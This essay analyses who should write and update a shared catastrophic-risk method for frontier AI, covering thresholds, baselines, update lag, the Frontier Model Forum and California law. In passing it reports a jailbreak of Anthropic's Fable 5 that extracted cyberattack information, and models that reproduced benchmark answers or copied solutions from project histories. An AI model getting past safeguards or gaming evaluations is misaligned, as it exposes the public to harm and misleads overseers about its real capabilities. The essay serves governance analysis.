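# Who Should Own and Update a Shared Risk Method for Frontier AI

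## What a shared risk method contains and what owning it involves

A shared risk method for frontier AI is a common set of rules, scenarios, tests and numerical conventions that different developers use to estimate the catastrophic risk of their models. The catastrophes are mainly biological or chemical attacks, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Frontier developers are companies and laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

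No shared risk method for frontier AI is in general use. Each developer estimates catastrophic risk in its own way, and several bodies now keep, or plan to keep, parts of a common method: an industry association, a planned self-regulatory body, formal standards committees, a European regulator, government institutes and independent researchers. The method's custodian is the body that writes it, decides on changes and settles how to interpret it. Three considerations matter in choosing a custodian: how easily the industry could sway it (capture), how long it would take to revise the method when capabilities change (update lag), and whether developers would use the method (adoption).

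### Separate frameworks and no common yardstick

A developer currently sets out its approach in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The idea dates from 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the original reasoning that a company that has publicly called it unsafe to train a model with capability X before safeguards Y exist has a strong reason to build Y in time. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had written one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

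All twelve documents cover deployment safeguards, accountability and future revisions, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capability during testing. A test that doesn't do this can make a model look safer than it is.

Even developers that set thresholds measure different things. The table compares how four of them worded a threshold for help with biological weapons, using the versions METR collected. Most group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

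| Developer and threshold | Who receives the help | Compared with what | What the help must lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | A baseline without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
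| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" (version 2.2, since replaced) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | No baseline in the wording | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| Microsoft, "High" | Experts for a novel threat, medium-skilled people for a known one | No baseline in the wording | Developing and delivering the threat |

Suppose all four companies tested the same model, and it could guide a novice through growing a known pathogen but gave no useful help with spreading it. The model would cross OpenAI's threshold as worded. It probably would not cross Anthropic's, because the novice still could not deploy the pathogen, and Microsoft's wording suggests the same result. Google DeepMind would first have to decide how much extra harm to expect from a pathogen that the attacker may never manage to release. The companies could honestly reach different verdicts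 on the same model, so a reader who saw "below threshold" from one company and "High" from another could not tell from those labels whose model was more dangerous.

Legislators have not yet closed this gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, but each developer defines its own thresholds. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories also define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, acknowledges "significant variation" in how companies implement their frameworks, and it wants to harmonise them partly so that outsiders can compare companies' assurances.

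### Four layers

A method that allowed such comparison would need four parts, or layers, and they go out of date at different speeds.

Process rules change the most slowly. They set when a developer must test, who reviews the results, who signs off and how much the public sees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has sections on the timing of its risk reports, redactions and the selection of outside reviewers. Most of these rules still apply when a new model comes out.

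Harm scenarios describe who attacks, with what resources, by what route and to what effect. In one of Meta's scenarios, small cells of low- and moderately skilled people reliably carry out complex laboratory protocols. In another, a well-resourced expert group scales up production of a dangerous agent. Scenarios need rewriting when a model opens a new route. OpenAI announced such a change on 1 September 2026, when it placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Scenarios that assume human hackers using an AI assistant would leave out that case.

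The method also contains tests, including question sets, coding tasks, trials that compare people working with and without a model, and attempts to break through a model's safeguards. Tests stop being useful when models become too capable for them or have been trained on the answers, and either can happen within months.

The method's parameters change fastest. These are the numbers used to turn test results into an estimate of risk, such as how many people attempt an attack each year and what share of misuse the safeguards stop. Some of them change when a developer builds a new model or repairs the safeguards on an old one.

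A change in one layer can change the numbers in another even when nothing in the world has changed, because a scenario determines which tests matter and the tests supply the parameters. For example, when METR enlarged its set of timed software tasks in January, its estimate of AI capability's doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 (METR 2026).

### The custodian's powers

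Ownership of a method consists of five powers: drafting, approving changes, interpreting the text, keeping the held-out tests, and judging results. One body can hold all five, or several can share them.

The people who draft a risk method choose which questions it covers, and those who approve it have the final say on the answers. A company that does both for its own framework can change it quickly. Anthropic logged changes to its policy or its safety roadmap on 2 April and 29 April 2026, and a further version took effect on 8 July. The 29 April change gave some power to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its ordinary shareholders, which may now request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers.

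The drawback of that speed is that the company writing the rules must also follow them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, the company announced that Astra had reached it. The rewrite may have been overdue, since the old framework had never been applied to such a model. But when the same company writes the rules and wants to release the product, outsiders have little means of telling whether a change is overdue or just convenient.

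Thresholds need interpretation because none is precise enough to settle every case. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI's own work. In its autumn 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside METR's outside assessment of the company and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment and writes in a personal capacity.) Words such as "sustained", "expect" and "plausibly" allow both readings. Under a shared method, somebody would have to choose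 between them, and the choice would bind every developer.

A held-out test is one that its keeper hides from developers so that nobody can train a model to pass it. The keeper has to write the tasks, run them on other people's models, and replace them as they leak or grow too easy. Running the tasks can also expose them, because a model's host can normally see what users send to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when METR tests an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download and run, it looks for a hosting company that retains no data.

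The last power, judging results, depends on what the judge may see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this. METR's staff had deep access to the company and could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings rested on them. Readers therefore have an outside judge's verdict but know that they cannot check most of the grounds for it. This is much better than a company's word for its own safety, but a rival or regulator still could not reproduce the result.

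### A worked estimate

An invented example shows how much depends on the parameters. Suppose that a method estimates the extra successful attacks that a model causes in a year as follows:

added successful attacks per year = attempts × baseline success rate × (uplift factor − 1) × (1 − share blocked by safeguards)

The baseline success rate is the attackers' chance of success without the model. The uplift factor is how many times higher that chance is with unrestricted use of the model. Subtracting 1 from this factor removes the attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

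Take 20 attempts a year and a baseline of 1 per cent, which means 0.2 successful attacks a year with no AI at all. Developer A puts the uplift factor at 2 and the share blocked at 90 per cent:

20 × 0.01 × (2 − 1) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02

Developer B uses the same model, the same scenario and the same formula, but puts the uplift factor at 5 and the share blocked at 50 per cent:

20 × 0.01 × (5 − 1) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

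A estimates that the model would add one successful attack every fifty years, and B estimates one every two and a half years. B's estimate is twenty times higher, with a factor of four coming from the uplift and a factor of five from the safeguards. If both companies had promised to hold back any model that added more than one attack every ten years, A would release this one and B would not.

A and B can reach different results without either being dishonest. A may have compared people who use the model with people who have today's search engines and older chatbots, while B compared them with people limited to the tools of 2021. A may have counted the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and B the share of determined attackers who still fail after a week of trying. Each choice is defensible, so a method that doesn't specify these conventions leaves the result open, and whoever sets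 them largely determines the result.

The formula also implies that a custodian should focus on the uplift factor and the share blocked. Attempts and baseline success are the same for every model, so they cancel out when models are compared. Errors in them make the estimates wrong in absolute terms but don't change how the models rank. Errors in the uplift factor and the share blocked do not cancel. The effect of a change in the share blocked also grows as safeguards get stronger: raising it from 90 to 95 per cent halves the estimate, while raising it from 50 to 55 per cent reduces the estimate by only a tenth. When a developer reports very strong safeguards, its risk estimate therefore depends most on the share blocked, and slightly overstating that share can make the estimate much too low.

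The formula also assumes that the model does not attract new attackers. If attempts rose from 20 to 30 a year because the model made the attack look feasible, developer A's other figures would give 0.13 added successful attacks a year instead of 0.02, more than six times as many. (The 30 attempts succeed at 1.1 times the baseline rate, which gives 0.33 successful attacks a year, against 0.2 without the model.) This assumption belongs to the scenario layer, so more careful parameter estimates would not correct it.

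### Observing capture and adoption

Capture is a drift of the method towards the interests of the companies it ought to constrain. Motives are hard to observe, but the custodian's budget shows who funds it and whether it could survive losing its largest contributor, and its statutes show who votes and who can block a change. The power to delay a change counts as much as a formal veto, because a company that can stall a stricter rule for a year can operate without it in the meantime.

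The fourth sign is whether the rules loosen under commercial pressure. A reviewer can check whether the models that were over a threshold under the old text would still be over it under the new one. If some would not, and the custodian has published no new evidence that those models are less dangerous than people thought, the rules have loosened. The reviewer can then compare the date of the change with the dates of product releases by the developer and its rivals.

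Loosening alone does not prove capture, because some commitments should be dropped. When Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argued that being honest about constraints was better than making promises the company would not keep. GovAI also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the company's new reports still relied largely on self-reporting. One company's sensible revision can thus lead to weaker commitments across the industry, which is one reason to judge a custodian on its record over several revisions.

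Adoption means that developers use the method without private alterations and publish results that others can compare. The number of signatures is a poor measure of adoption. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitment, but a year and a half later twelve had published a framework, and those frameworks differed too much to compare. A better measure would be the number of frontier developers that have reported results under the same version of the method and listed any departures from it.

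Developers have five main reasons to adopt a method or to stay away.

- Legal protection: following the method may count as compliance with a law, or help the company's defence in court.
- Market access: customers, insurers or investors may insist on it.
- Cost: testing takes staff, computing power and time before a release. A single run of METR's timed tasks involves about a thousand attempts and usually takes one to two weeks or more, and Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.
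- Confidentiality: results can reveal how a company builds its models, which was Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions.
- Rivals' participation: a company that adopts alone carries the cost alone.

The last of these explains why a developer may want common rules that it would not follow alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards across the industry.

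Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* treats the content of a standard, the incentive to follow it and the proof that a company does so as three separate needs. A custodian can supply the content and some of the proof, but the incentive mostly comes from elsewhere. Brundage would prefer fines under US federal law, and lists procurement rules, insurance criteria, investors' checks and conditions on the import of high-end chips as other possible sources. He thinks that having several independent sources of demand also guards against capture. This is plausible, because a developer that has softened one regulator gains less if its insurer and largest customers also apply the method. But it assumes that they all rely on the same unaltered text, or at least on texts that nobody can trade off against each other.

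### Update lag

Update lag is the time from a capability change that makes part of the method obsolete to the use of a revised version. It has four parts:

update lag = detection + drafting + approval + uptake

Updating a shared risk method has four stages. Detection lasts until somebody notices that a test, scenario or number no longer works. Drafting produces the replacement, approval makes it official, and uptake lasts until developers are using it. Detection depends on access to new models, drafting on expertise, approval on voting rules, and uptake on the developers themselves. Fast approval doesn't prevent late updates if nobody is monitoring the models.

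If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a lag of *L* months before the revision arrives. The middle column of the table assumes a *d* of 6 months, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. The right-hand column uses a current measurement, 3.6 months.

| Update lag | Growth if *d* = 6 months (assumed) | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months (measured) |
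|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | about 100 times |
| 36 months | 64 times | about 1,000 times |

The measured value comes from METR's time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then estimate the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Across all models since 2019, it has doubled about every six and a half months, so the assumed 6 months is close to the long-run average but slower than the current pace.

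The table is misleading as a measure of danger. Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The times humans need for the newest and longest tasks are also mostly estimates. The rate of doubling is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that changing the treatment of human times moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

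The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work with AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend implies. The gap is not surprising, because work inside a company is messy and often has no checkable answer. For a custodian, it means that *d* is itself a convention. The fast figure probably suits a risk such as automated hacking, where success is easy to verify, while a slower one probably suits a risk that depends on judgement or physical work.

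During two extra months of consultation, the horizon grows by a further factor of about 1.3 at a *d* of 6 and about 1.5 at a *d* of 3.6. METR's own record suggests how short a lag can realistically be. On 8 May 2026 it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and results from a longer set of tasks appeared on 20 November. The gap was more than six months even though METR needs no outside vote to change its tests, and at the current rate the horizon more than tripled in that time.

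### How a test wears out

The same process occurred with SWE-bench Verified, a test that the whole industry relied on. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write the repair. It passes if the repaired code passes the project's own tests, which the model cannot see. An earlier version of the benchmark contained many unfair problems, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of that version's problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. Developers soon quoted the score at almost every major release, and OpenAI used progress on such tasks in applying its own safety framework.

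Eighteen months later OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), the company reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one case a correct repair failed unless the model, by chance, gave a new function the same name as the original programmer had.

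That comes to about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved every fair problem and no faulty one would score roughly 84 per cent, so the leading models probably had only about three points left to gain legitimately.

The answers had also leaked into training data, because the benchmark's problems come from public code that developers use to train their models. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For at least some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. Google's model needed only a problem's identification number to do so. Rising scores therefore partly reflected how much of the test models had already seen in training.

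Finding the fault took most of the update lag, and drafting took no time because a replacement already existed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. That paper reported that scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and estimated that about 30 per cent of the problems were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. Encouragingly for detection, AI agents did much of the checking, and OpenAI thinks such faults are now easier to find than they were a short time ago.

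Organizations responded to the tests' flaws at different times because no one had the authority to retire either test for everybody. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI reported problems with it. The firm had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The research group Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its software for running the older test, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026, the same month OpenAI gave that test up. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now marks the test as flawed.

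## The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models had all been exposed to answers to SWE-bench Verified, could have agreed on a replacement through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The same six companies were still its members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director's testimony to a US House subcommittee. xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

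### Who pays and who decides

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations rather than charities. It does not lobby. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, and a board of their representatives oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The six board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) include Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Google DeepMind's senior director for frontier policy and public affairs. None of the six has a title in safety testing or safety research.

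The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the members paid equal shares, each would have given about $500,000 in 2025, and losing one would have cut the Forum's income by a sixth. The Forum's *Membership* page requires at least three years of financial support from each company. Counting those years from the date of joining, the founders' minimum ended in July 2026, and Amazon's and Meta's ends in May 2027.

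Outsiders have no seat on the Forum's board. In 2023 the companies promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*), and they still promised a global advisory board in a 2024 version of the mission page. The current version mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

Members' staff and outside experts contribute to the reports through workstreams on biology, cyber risk, security and safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page states that reports will be published "following careful review", but names no reviewers and gives no voting rule. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether one company can block a text, or how much members' objections change a draft.

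### What the 2025 reports settle

The Forum published four technical reports in 2025 on how to put a safety framework into practice. Two are directly relevant to a shared risk method. One covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the other covers choosing risks and setting thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment. In a relative capability assessment, a company compares a new model's scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker on every test, the company can stop there. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify what holds attackers back, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, and testers check whether the model removes that obstacle. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and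 the company compares their success rates.

The Forum suggests a rough order for its three kinds of assessment. A relative assessment usually suffices for a model well behind the frontier, a bottleneck assessment comes next, and a threat simulation is for models with no identifiable bottleneck left. The Forum also sensibly advises prompting all models in the same way, keeping the testers separate from the developers, and moving to harder benchmarks when the old ones no longer distinguish between models. But it calls the report a "snapshot" of current practice and adds that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid", so a company that departs from the three kinds of assessment has not broken any rule.

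The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) goes somewhat further because it records agreement. A risk belongs in a safety framework if the model makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could be sudden or irreversible. The Forum sees a consensus forming on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. In June 2025, each member's framework covered at least two of these areas.

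The Forum also separates two thresholds that companies often treat as one. An enabling capability threshold is the point at which a model without safeguards could make extreme harm possible. A threshold for acceptable training or deployment determines whether the company may go ahead once safeguards are in place. Members use their own names for the first (Google has "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon "Critical Capability Thresholds"). The Forum found no standard numerical definition of severe harm among developers, though governments have such definitions. The UK's national risk register, which the Forum cites, counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

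Two members could follow both reports and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose they test equally capable models for biological risk. Company A runs the usual benchmarks, finds that its model scores about the same as its last release, and reuses that release's safeguards. Company B runs a threat simulation with 40 novices, in which 2 of the 20 without the model complete the steps, compared with 8 of the 20 who have it. Company B decides that its model has crossed the capability threshold and delays the launch to strengthen the safeguards. Company A could not have found this with its test, because comparing a model with an older one repeats any mistake the company made in clearing the older one.

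A third company could call Company B's figures inconclusive, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in fifteen. A shared method would have to specify which kind of assessment a model needs, how many people take part and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### A fixed or a moving baseline

Company B also had to decide what tools the 20 people without its model could use, which set the baseline for measuring the model.

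The Forum distinguishes two ways to choose a baseline for measuring risk. With a static historical standard, developers always measure risk against the world as it was at a set date, such as 2023. With a marginal risk assessment, they count only the risk a model adds beyond what is already available, including other companies' models.

A hypothetical example shows how far the two diverge. A novice starts with a 1 per cent chance of carrying out a certain attack. Six developers then release one model each, one after another, and each model raises that chance by a third over the best tool already available. All six developers require stronger safeguards for a model that at least doubles a novice's chance.

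| Release | Novice's chance of success | Verdict against the best earlier tool | Verdict against the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3% | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Second | 1.8% | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Third | 2.4% | Below threshold | Over |
| Fourth | 3.2% | Below threshold | Over |
| Fifth | 4.2% | Below threshold | Over |
| Sixth | 5.6% | Below threshold | Over |

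With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to about 1.1. If all six companies use the moving baseline, none has broken its own rule. The Forum calls this "risk creep", in which many small increases, each below the threshold, add up to a large one.

There is still a serious argument for the moving baseline. If anybody can download a model that gives the same help, withholding another one protects nobody. This holds for a single company deciding alone, provided that the earlier model really is as useful to attackers. It fails when every company reasons this way, because each treats the previous release as a given. The fixed baseline errs in the other direction, since the third developer in the table has to pay for stronger safeguards even though its model's proportional increase was no larger than the first developer's. The Forum also objects that a fixed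 baseline ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

The choice of baseline affects revenue because safeguards use computing power, delay launches and sometimes turn away customers with legitimate requests. With a fixed baseline, a careful company bears those costs while a rival sells a similar model without them, and the Forum warns that this could "handicap development". With a moving baseline, the rival's release immediately relaxes the careful company's obligations. The least careful developer then sets the reference point for everybody, even if it isn't a Forum member. The reference point also seldom comes back down, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

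The table below combines the Forum's June 2025 survey of its members with the threshold wordings that METR collected. Anthropic has since replaced its framework.

| Member | What the company compares its model with | What a rival's behaviour can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for biological and chemical threats | Safeguards, if a rival has verifiably released a similar system without comparable ones |
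| Anthropic | The world of 2023 | Safeguards, if a rival passes the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google | A world without generative AI, for weapons threats | Whether it adopts its own protocols at all, and the level of security |
| Microsoft | Tools available now, including open-weight models | The baseline itself |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | The baseline itself |
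| Amazon | Existing tools and public research | The baseline itself |

Three members thus let rivals change the baseline. The other three keep it fixed when they judge what a model can do, but let rivals affect how they respond. Their conditions for doing so differ a good deal. OpenAI must first confirm that relaxing a safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, must announce the change, and must remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promised to stay more conservative than the other developer and to press for regulation. Google used looser wording, saying that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

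The Forum left the matter open and noted that common practices across the industry would help. It suggested only that developers commit to standards as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards for others to check them. That would stop a company from undercutting the norm, but the norm itself shifts over time. Taking either side would have contradicted the published framework of at least one member that helps fund the Forum, which may be why it didn't choose.

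A shared method could require developers to report both the increase a new model adds to today's tools and the total increase since 2023. A threat simulation with three groups (2023 tools, today's tools, and today's tools plus the new model) would measure both. This design would cost more, and the 2023 group would become harder to recruit each year because people who have used newer models keep what they learned.

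### How quickly the Forum updates its texts

The Frontier Model Forum publishes new texts fairly often and hardly ever revises old ones. At the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, none of them a second edition. Four of the technical reports came out between 22 April and 4 August 2025, and the fifth, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), followed in February.

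By then the report on capability assessments was fifteen months old, long enough for METR's time horizon to grow nearly sixfold if it doubles every six months. The report's advice about separating testers from developers still holds up reasonably well. Its list of commonly used benchmarks belongs to the fast-changing layer, and the Forum expected the list to become outdated. The Forum put slow-changing and fast-changing material in one document and has not replaced the fast-changing part.

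A newer text shows what the Forum can do under pressure. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's March 2025 agreement to share information about such vulnerabilities, but the industry had no agreed scale for rating a jailbreak's severity.

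Anthropic put the model back into service and published its own draft severity scale, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. The Forum's version came out around 10 November, when *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) covered it. The process took about five months from the incident, including more than four months after Anthropic, a Forum member, had published its draft.

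The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents Version 1.0 of a framework that is much closer to a shared method than the 2025 reports are. An assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories: how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily attackers can use it, and how easily they could discover it. The combined scores place the jailbreak in a tier. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which is the right test for a shared method. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will then issue an updated version.

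No company has started using the new scale. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied approving statements for the launch, but none promised in its statement to publish ratings on the scale. Meta supplied no statement, though that may mean very little.

### Inside knowledge and weakened pledges

The case for leaving the method with the Forum is that its members' engineers see models months before outsiders do and can discuss findings that a company would redact from a public report. The March 2025 agreement covers dangerous capabilities as well as vulnerabilities and threats, so a member could warn the others that a test had stopped working long before any academic noticed. The Forum also helps fund the test layer through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million collaboration with philanthropic donors that it now manages. The fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test,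 a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems.

The argument against the Forum owning the shared risk method is that its members have a conflict of interest. Every board member works for a developer that gains from a lenient threshold, and the Forum's member companies can withdraw all of its income.

It is hard to judge whether this has already distorted the reports. The usual evidence of capture is a rule loosened just before a product launch, which cannot exist here because the Forum has set no firm rule and revised no text. Capture in a body like this would more probably make the reports vague. But they may also be vague because the science of testing was young in 2025 and a premature standard could have locked in bad tests. That explanation weakens every year that the baseline question stays open.

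The members' own pledges give clearer evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades companies twice a year with a panel of outside experts. For the Summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the Forum's six members, had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. The index does not grade the other two members. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

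Some of the companies justified the change by saying they would hold back only if their competitors did. Google had already argued in its earlier framework that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them. Anthropic also argued that a company should not keep promising what it no longer expects to do, and GovAI largely accepted this. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each endorsed the option of a slowdown, but none of the companies had offered to slow down first. The institute pointed out that these calls depended on several well-resourced companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping together on verifiable terms.

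The institute has a position in this debate, and a company's conduct can differ from its pledges. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. Yet in late November it delayed training its next model over safety concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But rivals cannot plan around a voluntary delay as they could around a rule.

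The weakened pledges and the moving baseline have the same cause: a company makes its own duty depend on what its competitors do. A shared method that bound every company would remove that excuse. The Forum can't supply one because it has no published way to penalise members and no authority over xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, each of which received an F from the reviewers. The chemical industry ran a voluntary safety code under similar conditions for years. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a separate standards body, so they seem to have reached a similar view of the Forum's limits.

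### How a voluntary report gains legal weight

A Forum report can still matter in law. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires the developers it covers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty. If a company adopts a Forum text in its framework, the state can therefore hold the company to that text.

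Voluntary practices have become law before. In *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, Gupta (2024) describes how social media companies set up complaint systems years before the European Union and India made them compulsory. Gupta also warns that companies apply voluntary practices unevenly. Meta disclosed the training data of its first LLaMA model in the model card, a summary document published with the model, but did not do so for the next version.

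The California law's wording favours the Forum, because a text that six of the largest developers have agreed on is an obvious candidate for industry consensus. But a developer must only describe its approach to best practices and need not adopt any particular one. The Forum's reports do little to constrain developers further. A company could cite the 2025 report on capability assessments to support almost any serious testing method, and the report on thresholds to support either baseline. The jailbreak scale would be more useful to a regulator, because a company that had adopted it would have to explain a missing or implausible score.

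California's officials are still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's logic as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. A year after the law passed, the report treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It calls for California to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI, which suggests that the pool of experts is small.

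The level of detail officials require matters most for a shared method. The reference to best practices will have no effect if they accept a framework that only lists the Forum's publications. Asking which baseline a company used, what its control group had access to and why it departed from a published scale will get them comparable answers even without a common method, and will give companies a reason to agree on one. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's practice could spread.

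California may not wait for that. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. These monitors would need a written standard to check the laboratories against, and the Forum's 2025 reports are too permissive to serve as one.

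## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

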